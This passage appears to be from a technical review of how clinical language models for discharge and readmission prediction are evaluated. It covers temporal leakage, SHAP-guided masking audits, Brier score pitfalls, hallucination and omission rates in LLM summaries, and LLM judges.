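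The discharge summary is a poor input for deciding whether a patient should leave, because it records a decision the doctors have already made, and the patient has often gone by the time it is signed. If she leaves at 11 a.m. and the doctor signs the summary at 6 p.m., a high risk score can put her on the next day's call list but can't keep her in the hospital another night. Khezrimotlagh (2026), in *Prediction of 30-Day All-Cause Hospital Readmissions*, describes this as a "timeliness-accuracy trade-off", in which many of the most accurate models need documents that arrive too late to prompt a pharmacist's review or a social worker's visit on the ward.

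The readmission results for NYUTron and ClinicRealm both came from discharge notes, so they support using such models to plan follow-up. Using the models to help decide when to discharge a patient would require a new test on the notes available before that decision. A hospital could run a model on an early draft of the summary, but the published accuracy was measured on finished summaries.

### The UC Irvine audits

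Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, looked for discharge plans left in notes that had passed a time filter. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) published the first audit in February, in *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints*, and the second appeared in November, in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026). The data covered 1,956 planned spine operations at one academic hospital. Patients went home the next day after 438 of them (22%) and stayed longer after the rest.

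The team first fine-tuned BioClinicalBERT, a clinical encoder, to predict next-day discharge from up to 512 tokens of notes. They removed no words at this stage. They built this model to expose the shortcuts that such a model learns, not for use on a ward.

They then calculated SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the words that produced it. For token i in a note of n tokens, the value is:

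φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

S ranges over every set of the other tokens, and f(S) is the model's probability when only the tokens in S are visible. The formula averages the change in probability when token i becomes visible, over every order in which the tokens could be revealed.

In an invented two-word example, a model gives a 20% chance of discharge with neither word visible, 40% with only "home", 50% with only "tomorrow" and 90% with both. "Home" adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 30 points. "Tomorrow" adds 30 or 50, so its value is 40. The two values add up to the full rise of 70 points. A note of 512 tokens has far too many combinations to try, so Cho and colleagues estimated the values from a limited number of model runs.

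Next they masked a word in the training notes if its average SHAP value was among the largest (the top 1% in the February paper) and it was on a prepared list of discharge terms such as "discharge", "dc", "home" and "tomorrow". Finally, they retrained the same encoder with the same settings on the masked notes.

"Discharge", "dc" and phrases about leaving soon were repeatedly among the largest contributors to the probe's positive predictions, even though the notes had passed the time filter. This is the audits' most useful finding, and it is believable because surgeons do write such things on the day of an operation. Neither paper reports what share of the predictions came from these words, so the size of the effect is unknown.

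| Model | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder on original notes | 0.88 | 61% | 68% | 0.093 |
| Encoder after masking | 0.85 | 66% | 57% | 0.071 |
| Structured data only (LightGBM) | 0.95 | 69% | 62% | 0.042 |

After masking, the encoder missed more next-day discharges but raised fewer false alarms. The February paper gives the same figures, rounded, for the same comparison, so the two papers appear to describe one experiment. The second should not count as a replication of the first.

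The fall in AUROC may be due to chance, since the standard error of an AUROC of 0.88 is about 0.02 on a test set of this size (88 next-day discharges and 304 longer stays). The November paper also acknowledges that the team ran no control that masked an equal number of random words, so some of the change could come from masking in general.

Masking is also an incomplete remedy. In the paper's example, it removes only the word "tomorrow" from "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled". The remaining text still suggests that the surgeon expects the patient to go home soon, and Cho and colleagues accept that a language model may infer the missing word from the words around it.

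### A time filter that depends on the outcome

The way the team chose the notes is a larger problem. For patients who went home the day after surgery, they kept notes from the day of surgery. For everyone else, they dropped all notes from the day before discharge onward.

If the day of surgery is day 0, a patient who goes home on day 1 has notes from day 0, the day before discharge, when staff are most likely to write "home tomorrow". For a patient who goes home on day 4, the equivalent notes are from day 3, and the rule removes them. The data therefore contain notes from the day before discharge for every next-day patient and for nobody else. A longer-stay patient's notes could still include a "home tomorrow" that turned out to be wrong, but a correct one could appear only in the next-day group.

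A hospital could not apply this rule to a patient still in the hospital, because it would need to know the discharge date in advance. The rule may also have partly caused the problem that the audit found. In ordinary notes, "home tomorrow" eventually appears for most patients who go home, and a model trained on those notes would learn a weaker link between the phrase and a next-day discharge.

Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, describe a similar mistake as a "common leak". It occurs when researchers use records from admission to the onset of sepsis for patients who develop it, but records of the whole stay for patients who don't. A model can then use signs of an approaching discharge to identify the patients who never had sepsis.

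The November paper elsewhere describes its inputs as notes from the day of surgery. If the team had used only those notes for all patients, there would be no imbalance. But the rule as written also allows later notes for patients who stayed longer, and any mention of the second day after surgery reveals that the patient did not go home on the first. Using the same cut-off for everyone, such as all notes stored by 8 p.m. on the day of surgery, would fix this.

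### What the Brier scores can support

Both papers conclude that masking made the predictions better calibrated, and both rely largely on the Brier score. It is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability for patient i, and yᵢ is 1 if the patient went home the next day and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A prediction of 10% scores 0.01 if the patient stays and 0.81 if she goes home.

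The Brier score depends heavily on how common the outcome is. If a fraction π of patients go home the next day and a model gives every patient the probability π, its score is π(1 − π). This uninformative prediction scores about 0.17 for an outcome that happens to 22% of patients and 0.038 for one that happens to 4%. For this reason, Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, warns against comparing scores between groups with different outcome rates.

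The February paper's main masking result appears to make that comparison. In this experiment, Cho and colleagues trained four conventional classifiers on word counts from the notes and structured data. Before the SHAP-guided masking, the LightGBM classifier correctly flagged 51 of the 70 next-day discharges among 313 validation patients and raised 17 false alarms. After masking, LightGBM and the two other tree-based models flagged no patients, while their Brier scores fell from about 0.10 to between 0.02 and 0.03.

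When a model predicts that every patient will stay, the share of its predictions that are correct equals the share of patients who stayed. That share is 0.96 in the masked results, so only about 4% of patients went home the next day, compared with 70 of 313 (22%) in the unmasked validation set. Masking words can't change when patients went home, so either the masked results come from a different mix of patients or the table contains an error.

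A second calculation leads to the same conclusion. These models flagged a patient when the probability reached 0.5. If they flagged nobody, each next-day patient had a probability below 0.5 and added more than 0.25 to the sum of squared errors. With 70 such patients among 313, the Brier score would be at least 70/313 × 0.25, or 0.056. The reported scores are about half that or less.

One way to allow for prevalence is the Brier skill score, which *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) describes as comparing a model's Brier score with that of a naive system. A common version is 1 minus the ratio of the two, so a score of 0 means the model does no better than predicting the average for every patient. LightGBM's skill score was 1 − 0.09/0.174, or 0.48, before masking and 1 − 0.02/0.038, or 0.47, after masking, when prevalence was 4%. The second figure is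 very rough because the Brier scores are rounded to two decimals, but it no longer shows an improvement.

Other details suggest that something besides the masking changed. Logistic regression's AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.93 after the team removed information from its input. According to the paper, fixed rules had already masked "discharge", "dc" and similar terms before the SHAP-guided step, so that step should have had little left to remove.

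Cho and colleagues interpret the lack of alarms as a shift to conservative behaviour, and they rightly warn that a model which never flags anyone is useless at that cut-off. A simpler explanation is that if only 4% of patients go home the next day, a well-calibrated model may give few or no patients a probability above 50%.

The encoder's improvement, from 0.093 to 0.071, is stronger evidence if both versions made predictions for the same patients. Its Brier score improved even though its ranking got slightly worse, so its calibration probably improved. According to the February paper, the team gave extra weight to next-day discharges in training, which tends to push probabilities too high. Anything that lowered them would then improve the score, so a simple recalibration might have worked as well as masking.

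This comparison also shows signs of a prevalence problem. If 22% of the patients went home the next day, the structured-data model's sensitivity and positive predictive value imply that it misclassified about 15% of patients. At a cut-off of 0.5, those errors alone would contribute at least 0.037 to its Brier score of 0.042. Its other predicted probabilities would have to be very close to 0 or 1, which is hard to believe.

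Even on a single group of patients, a low Brier score does not establish good calibration. In Hoessly's simulations, a model that overstated every risk by ten percentage points scored 0.064 in one group, while the correct probabilities scored 0.168 in another. A table comparing predicted with actual discharge rates, for patients not used to fit the model, would be more informative. The February paper plots this comparison as curves, but its calibrated models appear to have been adjusted on the same validation patients used to judge them.

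### Signs that staff have already recognised the danger

A prediction can also come from information that was available in time and still be useless to staff because it adds nothing to what they already know. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with an early sepsis model from Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software. It is the clearest published example of the problem, but the model is several years old and used structured data, so its results are weak evidence of what current LLMs can do.

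The figures come from Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They examined 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. The model updated its score every 20 minutes. The team assumed that clinicians had begun to suspect sepsis by the time they first ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, and measured accuracy over three periods.

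| Predictions included | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the first of those orders as well | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, an order came before the patient met the formal criteria. The model's inputs included antibiotics, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor had started treatment. Once the team excluded predictions made after the first order, the model performed no better than chance.

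Copied judgment does not account for the whole fall in AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47. Kamran and colleagues also built a comparison model that excluded clinicians' orders and used mainly vital signs, nursing scores and past visits, and its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. Earlier predictions are based on less data, and the patient may not yet look ill.

The team's method of scoring each stay probably made the fall look worse. They used the highest score in the allowed period, so a longer period gave more chances of a high score. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within 5 hours, which allows about 15 predictions. The median stay without sepsis was 86 hours, or about 258 predictions. Where nothing cut the period short, a patient without sepsis had many more chances of a high score than one with it. This could explain why an AUROC was below 0.5, and it is another case of a time window that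 depends on the outcome.

Epic disputed the study's implications. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had studied the same model in clinical settings with different workflows and reported benefits for patients. However, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reported a median warning time of 0 minutes in two county emergency departments.

The result also does not carry over to Epic's newer model. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the sepsis criteria, and 0.80 to 0.90 when the team counted only predictions made before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order. Most of its accuracy therefore did not depend on those orders.

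The result also depends on which clinical order is used as the stopping point. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, stopping at the first blood culture or antibiotic order did not reduce AUROC under the widely used Sepsis-3 definition, but stopping at the first lactate order reduced it to 0.75. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the analysis with several plausible signs of recognition. They also caution that an order only approximates when a doctor first became worried, and that a routine screening test may not reflect any worry.

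Warning times need the same scrutiny. Yang and colleagues split a model's lead time into two parts:

time from alert to event = (time from alert to recognition) + (time from recognition to event)

Suppose a doctor orders cultures at 8 a.m., the model raises an alert at 9 a.m. and the patient meets the sepsis criteria at 2 p.m. The model's developers can truthfully report a five-hour warning, but the alert came an hour after the doctor ordered cultures. This worry is realistic because in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians who read case descriptions would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patients met the Sepsis-3 definition.

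It is probably harder to tell whether a model relied on clinicians' own suspicions when it uses clinical notes than when it uses structured data. Antibiotic orders are easy to remove from a table, but in a note a clinician may write "looks worse than yesterday" or record a call to intensive care. Auditors can still use the same method, choosing a sign of recognition, such as the first written suspicion of sepsis, and testing the model only on notes stored before it. This gives only an approximate answer, because doctors may write their suspicions down late or not at all.

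### When a doctor's plan is fair to use

A doctor's judgment can still be a legitimate input. Lasko and colleagues point out that human experts use the same kind of information, as when a radiologist wants to know who ordered a scan and why. They see no reason to deny a model what it can infer from its input. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) similarly argues that whether an input is a problem depends partly on how staff will use the prediction, so the familiar advice, a "no time machine rule", is too simple.

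The case for leaving discharge plans in the notes is strongest for bed planning. A bed manager wants to know how many beds will be free tomorrow, so masking "home tomorrow" would remove the most useful phrase in the record. The manager doesn't need an opinion independent of the surgeons'. If fifty surgical notes contain fifty plans in different words, software that finds and counts them saves work.

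Individual errors also matter less when the aim is to predict a total. Before masking, the LightGBM classifier flagged 68 of the 313 validation patients for discharge, and 70 went home. The totals were close because the 17 false alarms nearly offset the 19 missed discharges. A manager who needed only the total would have had a nearly correct figure, but a nurse using the same predictions to arrange transport would have booked it for 17 patients who did not go home, a quarter of those flagged.

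The same input is circular for a surgeon deciding whether a patient is ready to go home. If she writes "likely home tomorrow" and the model returns 90%, she may take the number as a second opinion when it mostly reflects her own. Yang and colleagues prove that if clinicians' recorded actions contain no information about the outcome beyond the clinicians' judgment and the model's other inputs, the part of the prediction that comes from those actions can't add any information either.

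A model could still help the surgeon by identifying patients whose plan is about to fail, such as a man marked for home tomorrow whose pain and mobility notes suggest he won't be ready. This can be tested by measuring the model's accuracy among patients with the same written plan. A model that only detects the plan would have an AUROC of about 0.5 in that group, however well it did on the ward as a whole.

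## Clinicians checking model output against the record

In a clinician review, doctors or other trained readers compare a model's output with the record it came from and mark each mistake. The output may be a summary, a list of follow-up tasks or the reasons for a prediction. An audit can show that the word "stroke" raised a patient's predicted risk, but someone has to read the chart to find out whether the patient ever had a stroke.

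### How a review works

Reading charts is slow, so reviewers check only a sample. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, drew 100 visits at random from about 202,000 at the University of California, San Francisco. A random sample lets reviewers estimate how common errors are. Some reviewers read only the cases where a prediction turned out wrong, which can suggest why a model fails but not how often.

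Clinicians have to check model output for both unsupported statements and omissions. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), two doctors checked every sentence of each AI-written note against the consultation transcript and counted unsupported sentences as hallucinations. They also marked any clinically relevant sentence in the transcript that the note left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements. Reviewers can check the reasons for a prediction in much the same way. In *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*, if a model cited a heart rate of 120, evaluators looked for that value in the vital signs. They also looked for invented social details, such as homelessness that the model had guessed from demographic data.

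Reviewers then grade the errors by severity. Asgari and colleagues called an error "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. Williams and colleagues used a scale from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death). Both methods rate what could happen if a clinician relied on the text. They don't measure whether an error would shift a prediction, which even an error that is harmless to a clinician could do.

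Two reviewers will often agree simply because errors are rare and both found nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the reviewers agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each marks an error. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

The UCSF reviewers agreed on omissions 91.9% of the time before discussing their differences. That figure appears to cover 2,000 judgments (100 visits, two models and ten sections per summary). Most sections had no omission, and the final count for GPT-4 was 64 omissions in 1,000 sections. If each reviewer had marked 6.4% of sections, they would have agreed on 88% by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.3. This rough estimate fits Williams and colleagues' explanation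 that clinicians differ over what belongs in a summary.

### Kinds of reading error

The extracts in this table are invented.

| Error | In the notes | In the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | "Lives alone. No services at home." | "Daughter visits daily." |
| Omission | "Eating well. Two falls on the ward this week." | "Eating well." |
| Missed negation | "CT chest: no clot seen." | "Clot on chest CT." |
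| Old problem taken as current | "Alcohol dependence, sober since 2011." | "Alcohol dependent." |
| Relative's illness given to the patient | "Brother had a stroke at 50." | "Previous stroke." |
| Wrong weight | "Hip repair Monday. Pain controlled, managing stairs." | "Major surgery this week, so not ready to leave." |

A reviewer can usually settle whether the model missed a negation by pointing to a line in the chart. It is harder to judge whether the model gave a fact too much or too little weight, because every fact in the output may be correct. For example, a model might treat an operation on Monday as more important than how the patient managed the stairs today, and two doctors may disagree about whether that is a mistake.

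Real errors don't always fit into one category. One GPT-4 summary at UCSF described a former drinker who had never smoked as a former smoker. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), a physician noticed that the summary had changed "severe" narrowing of a heart valve to "moderate". Other errors involve timing. Raters for *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* found drugs listed as given when the referring doctor had only considered them or had them ready, and 2 of 31 summaries put events in the wrong order.

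### The missed discharges at Michigan

*Large Language Models for the Prediction of Hospital Discharge* (Bell, Guzman and colleagues, University of Michigan, June 2026) tested Llama 3.3-70B, an openly available model, on 1,000 random inpatients from 2024. The researchers gave the model notes from the previous day up to 6 a.m. and asked whether each patient would go home that day, and why. Four trained reviewers then examined 202 wrong predictions, of which 24 were false positives (the model predicted a discharge that didn't happen) and 178 were false negatives (it missed a discharge that did).

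The false positives had three main causes. The model lacked information about a specialty's discharge rules, it did not account for the wishes of patients who were well enough to leave but were going to stay, or it relied on sparse or outdated notes. The false negatives came mostly from overly cautious predictions. The model gave too much weight to events early in the stay and to the complexity of an operation, and too little to how stable the patient was now. It also had trouble distinguishing problems that needed a hospital bed from those an outpatient clinic could manage.

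A wrong "ready to go" is usually more dangerous than a wrong "stay", because staff are still there if a patient kept in hospital gets worse. But some false positives are not near misses. If a patient was fit to leave but preferred to wait a day, a "ready to go" prediction counts as a false positive because the model was scored on whether patients left, not whether they could have left safely.

The 7-to-1 ratio of missed discharges to false alarms might look like sensible caution, but the counts alone don't give an error rate. Bell and colleagues don't report how many of the 1,000 patients went home. Even if the 202 errors were all the model made, its performance could have been poor or fairly good:

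| | If 200 went home | If 400 went home |
|---|---|---|
| Discharges correctly predicted | 22 | 222 |
| Sensitivity | 11% | 56% |
| Positive predictive value | 48% | 90% |

If 200 patients went home, a program that answered "stay" for everyone would have made 200 errors, two fewer than the model.

The causes of the errors are less certain than the counts. The reviewers relied on the model's own explanations, which may not reflect how it reached its answers. They also analysed only wrong predictions. The model may have given surgical complexity just as much weight in patients who did stay, where this gave the right answer. Reviewing a random sample of correct predictions as well would show which patterns are associated with errors.

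### How often summaries contain errors

Williams and colleagues studied the 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so their results are dated. Each summary covered a single emergency note for a patient who had gone home. Only 33% of GPT-4's summaries had no errors, compared with 10% of GPT-3.5's. Among GPT-4's summaries, 42% contained a hallucination, 47% left out something relevant, and 10% contained an inaccuracy, meaning that the summary misstated information that was correct in the note.

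Many of the hallucinations came partly from the test's design. In the most common kind, with 15 cases, GPT-4 filled in words that de-identification had removed from the note. In others, it added follow-up advice that suited the patient but that the doctor hadn't written down. Not counting these two kinds of error, 47% of the summaries were error-free. Invented follow-up may still affect predictions, though. GPT-4 made up specialist follow-up 11 times, and a model estimating readmission risk could give too low an estimate because of an appointment that doesn't exist.

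One senior physician rated the errors for potential harm, and the average score was 0.57 out of 7. But three errors scored 4 or more, which means potential for permanent harm. In the worst case, GPT-4 filled a redacted gap by saying the patient had vertigo, probably due to a stroke, when the patient had a migraine.

Asgari and colleagues reported much lower rates with GPT-4. Their doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 note sentences and omissions of 3.45% of 49,590 transcript sentences. However, these rates are per sentence, and the UCSF rates are per summary. The 450 notes had about 29 sentences each, so if hallucinations fell at random, the share of notes with at least one would be:

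1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹ ≈ 35%

The true share is probably lower because some prompts produced far more errors than others. Even so, 1.47% and 42% are much closer than they look. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for this kind of study, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for published hallucination rates, and some of that spread must come from researchers using different denominators.

Hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major (44% compared with 17%), and Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm. That is true of any single error, but omissions were so much more common that the notes contained 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations.

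Error rates also depend on what reviewers count as an error. In the study of transfer calls, raters marked a diagnosis of hepatic encephalopathy (confusion caused by liver failure) as a hallucination. Nobody had mentioned the diagnosis on the call, but the model had inferred it from the patient's confusion and cirrhosis. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that such inferences should not count as fabrication. That seems right for a summary that a doctor will read, but it's riskier when another model will use the summary, because an inferred diagnosis then looks the same as a confirmed one.

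*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the standard for confirming an error affects the count. The team ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which draft notes from conversations. AI models proposed and verified the errors, and clinicians checked a sample. Under a strict standard, 31.3% of the 565 notes had at least one verified failure. When the team gave the same reviewing model the same evidence but lenient instructions instead of strict ones, the share of suspected errors it upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

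There is less evidence on newer models that summarise hospital stays. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the hospital-course section of the discharge summary for 25 admissions. Two doctors reviewed a shortlist of possible omissions for each summary. On average, at least one doctor confirmed 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary, and both confirmed 2.8. The doctors saw only the shortlist, so there may have been more. Google has since released newer models, and the scribes were not identified by version, so neither study gives an error rate for the best models of late 2026. Still, the two studies make it unlikely that omissions disappeared when newer models replaced GPT-4.

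### From the summary to the prediction

When one model summarizes a patient's notes and a second makes a prediction from the summary, it's possible that nobody reads the summary first. Suppose the notes say that a patient has fallen twice and lives alone, and that a model given both facts would estimate a 20% risk of readmission. If the summary leaves out the falls, the estimate might drop to 9%. If the hospital phones every patient above 15%, this patient won't get a call. The second model may even treat the omission as evidence that the patient hasn't fallen.

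Some errors in a summary, such as a wrong date for an old operation, may not change the estimate, so the share of summaries with errors can overstate the share of predictions that errors spoil. The direct way to measure the damage is to correct the summaries, rerun the predictions and count how many patients cross the cut-off. A review of the final reasoning gives only indirect evidence. ClinicRealm's reviewers, for example, marked factual errors in 17 of 60 false alarms but didn't test whether fixing them would have changed the answer. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* describes one stroke case in which a model picked out the relevant details but added hallucinated content and reached the wrong conclusion.

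An extra step can also create errors. In one experiment, Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 break each consultation transcript into short facts before writing the note. Major hallucinations rose from 4 with a structured prompt to 25 with this method on the same 25 consultations, and major omissions rose from 24 to 47. Changing the wording of the structured prompt cut major hallucinations from 4 to 1. With so few consultations, the exact numbers mean little, but a rise from 4 to 25 is unlikely to be due to chance. The team was testing prompts for its own product.

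There is also evidence that summarising first can help. NYU Langone reports that nine language models predicted discharge to a nursing facility more accurately from ChatGPT's short summaries than from the full notes, so removing clutter can evidently help more than losing detail hurts. The best model was right 88% of the time, but about 15% of the hospital's inpatients go to a nursing facility, so if the test group was similar, always answering "home" would have been right 85% of the time.

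### Extracting what must happen after discharge

Some pipelines extract tasks from a discharge summary, such as a blood test in two weeks or a drug to stop. Dalmia, Mantravadi and Desikan (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Post-Discharge Clinical Action Extraction*, tested five LLMs on 100 MIMIC-III summaries in which experts had labelled the tasks. Each model first decided which sentences contained a task and then sorted the tasks in those sentences into seven types, so it could not classify a task if it had dropped the sentence in the first step.

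GPT-5.2 was the best LLM at finding tasks, but it found only 78.5% of the 1,771 sentences that contained one, missing about 380. An older fine-tuned encoder had a higher F1 score for finding tasks (0.866 against 0.813) and was also better at sorting them. Dalmia and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 clearly beat the older encoders, with a macro F1 of 0.895 against 0.668, but these two scores don't appear to be comparable. Macro F1 averages the F1 score over classes. The LLM's score covers two classes (task or no task), while the encoder's matches its published average over the seven types of task.

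Medication tasks were a weak point. GPT-5.2 found 39% of them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model, found 67%. Some of the misses were real errors. One summary recorded that the patient had started warfarin, a blood thinner, with a target range for the clotting test. A doctor would know that the patient now needs regular blood tests at home, but models often missed this task because the sentence describes something already done.

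Other "misses" resulted from how the experts had labeled the sentences. In one summary, they marked the antibiotics on the medication list as tasks but not the aspirin, and they also marked a sentence about antibiotic changes already made in hospital. Dalmia and colleagues argue that without reasons for the labels, it is impossible to separate a model's mistakes from the annotators' conventions. A hospital could not tell from the 39% how many patients would miss a needed drug change, so it would have to check the missed sentences one by one.

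### Errors already in the chart

Clinicians who check model output against the record treat the record as accurate. If a nurse wrote the wrong weight and the model repeated it, a reviewer who has only the chart will mark the output correct.

Clinician-written notes contain many errors that a model can repeat. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper to their study of scribes, Fox, Markham and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Missing facts were the most common kind. Some notes also turned a doctor's tentative remark about a bruise into a firm diagnosis. The standard was strict, since a good short note leaves things out on purpose, but these notes are still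 not a reliable reference for checking model output.

AI now writes part of the chart. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that 31.5% of US hospitals had generative AI in clinical use in 2024. According to the trade outlet Healthcare Innovation, a UCSF team found that LLM-written discharge narratives contained more errors than doctors' but were of comparable quality and had low potential for harm. Those errors could also affect a model that later uses the narratives to make predictions. Two of the three AI scribes that Fox and colleagues tested recorded a physical examination after telephone consultations, where none could have taken place. A doctor who remembers the call may notice the error, but a readmission model would process the normal findings as if someone had examined the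 patient.

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested how AI-written text in a record affects what other models write from it. They inserted AI-written summaries among the notes of 300 MIMIC-III admissions and had other models write the hospital course. For comparison, they inserted the same amount of copied human text. When the insertions made up half the record, the main model's accuracy rating was 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale with AI summaries than with copied text. This effect was modest, about half the normal variation between runs, but a text-similarity score fell for all seven models tested. Rewording human notes with AI did no measurable harm, so the problem was the content of the AI summaries, not their style.

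Copied human text did little damage in this experiment, which is somewhat reassuring about the heavy repetition in most charts, but only for LLMs that write summaries. The paper cites earlier work in which bloated notes made trained prediction models less accurate. The copied text also came from random points elsewhere in the same record, which is different from an outdated statement such as "requires oxygen" being carried into today's note.

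In a second experiment, the team added a diagnosis unsupported by the record, worded as a possibility. The main model repeated it in 24.6% of its summaries when it was related to the patient's main illness and 16.1% when it was not. The model nearly always kept the wording uncertain, and standard quality scores didn't change. A clinician who checked 24 cases judged only 14 of the added diagnoses to be unsupported. Seven of those 14 appeared in the summaries, and five of the seven seemed likely to lead to needless tests or a change in care.

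These experiments used artificial additions to old records and evaluated summaries, not predictions. They show that one model's mistake can carry over into the next model's output, but not how many readmission or discharge predictions this has affected.

Training models on AI-written text poses a different risk from reading it. In one study, He and colleagues trained models on clinical text, had them generate more, trained fresh copies on only that output, and repeated the cycle. By the fourth round, none of the sampled radiology reports mentioned masses, nodules or fractures. This was a worst case, since no hospital would train on AI text alone. Mixing in real records with quality filtering largely preserved the variety of the generated text. AI-written notes should be labeled so that developers can limit their share of the training data.

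### Automated checking and its blind spots

Clinicians can't read every summary, so developers use a second LLM as a "judge" to compare the text with its source. *Artificial Authority*, a review of such judges, describes one whose quality scores closely matched those of physicians. The judge took 22 seconds to rate a summary, while a physician took about ten minutes. Fox and colleagues cite a judge that agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of individual statements in hospital-course summaries.

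Omissions are much harder to catch than added or altered facts, because the judge has no sentence to check. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for one planted error, and measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the intact one. This would happen 50% of the time by chance. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 79% to 94% for added or altered facts, but only 50% to 63% for omissions. Rewording the instructions or taking a vote among several runs didn't produce a usable detector.

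The model detected omissions better when it listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of intact ones. Another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. If a hospital used the first version on summaries of which 47% had an omission, as at UCSF, about nine in ten flags would be correct, but 41% of the summaries that passed would still have an omission, only slightly less than the 47% before checking.

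Checks work better when a clinician decides in advance what the summary must contain. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, clinicians listed the key facts for each inpatient case, and several LLMs voted on whether the discharge summary included them. The vote agreed with a panel of seven physicians at a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single expert. Clinicians still have to choose the facts, however, and a fixed list can't cover every error. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted mistakes in answers to medical questions and scored the answers against lists of criteria. One answer with a hundredfold dosing error scored about the same as the safe version.

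Links from each detail in a summary to its source note, as in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, let clinicians check the contents faster but don't help them find omissions. To find those, OmitEHR, which produced the shortlists for Lin and colleagues' doctors, learns from old discharge summaries which sentences in the notes clinicians tend to include. It picks the 100 most important sentences from a new patient's notes, and an LLM checks whether the summary covers them. This takes under 20 seconds and costs at most 13 cents per summary. The doctors confirmed 5.6 omissions per summary from its shortlists, compared with 3.3 from those of a system that used an LLM to judge importance.

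Because this approach learns what doctors usually write in a hospital course, it can miss details that matter for predictions. If doctors rarely mention that a patient will have no one at home after discharge, OmitEHR will probably rank a sentence saying so low, even where it would have changed the estimated risk of readmission.

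## Controlled experiments on models and clinicians

Experiments can show whether a mistake in a model's summary changed its prediction, while clinician reviews can show only that the summary is wrong. Researchers take one patient's notes, change a single detail, and compare the model's predictions for the two versions. If everything else stays the same, any difference comes from either the edit or the model's ordinary variation between runs. The edited notes describe a patient who never existed, so researchers have no outcome to check and cannot tell whether the prediction changed by the right amount.

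### Changing a vital sign

*DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 1,001 intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV. The researchers cut each discharge summary down to what staff knew at admission, then changed one vital sign at a time, for example raising the heart rate from 89 to 120. Eight LLMs predicted from each version whether the patient would die in hospital and how long the intensive-care stay would last.

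The predicted risk of death should rise when a vital sign is edited to be more abnormal and fall when it is edited to be more normal. With full notes, the risk moved in the expected direction 67% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for guessing. With a short template listing only vital signs and demographics, it did so 88% of the time. The edits changed the model's yes-or-no answer in 4.4% of cases with full notes and 21.9% with templates.

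Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that models may give important changes in vital signs too little weight because the surrounding text dilutes them. That is possible, but the edited notes still describe the original patient in every other respect, and a doctor would also worry less about one fast pulse if the rest of the note described a patient who was doing well. The models were also poor predictors at their default cut-off. The best model was correct for about 88% of patients when given full notes, while predicting survival for every patient would have been correct for about 93%.

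### Wording, irrelevant facts and repeated runs

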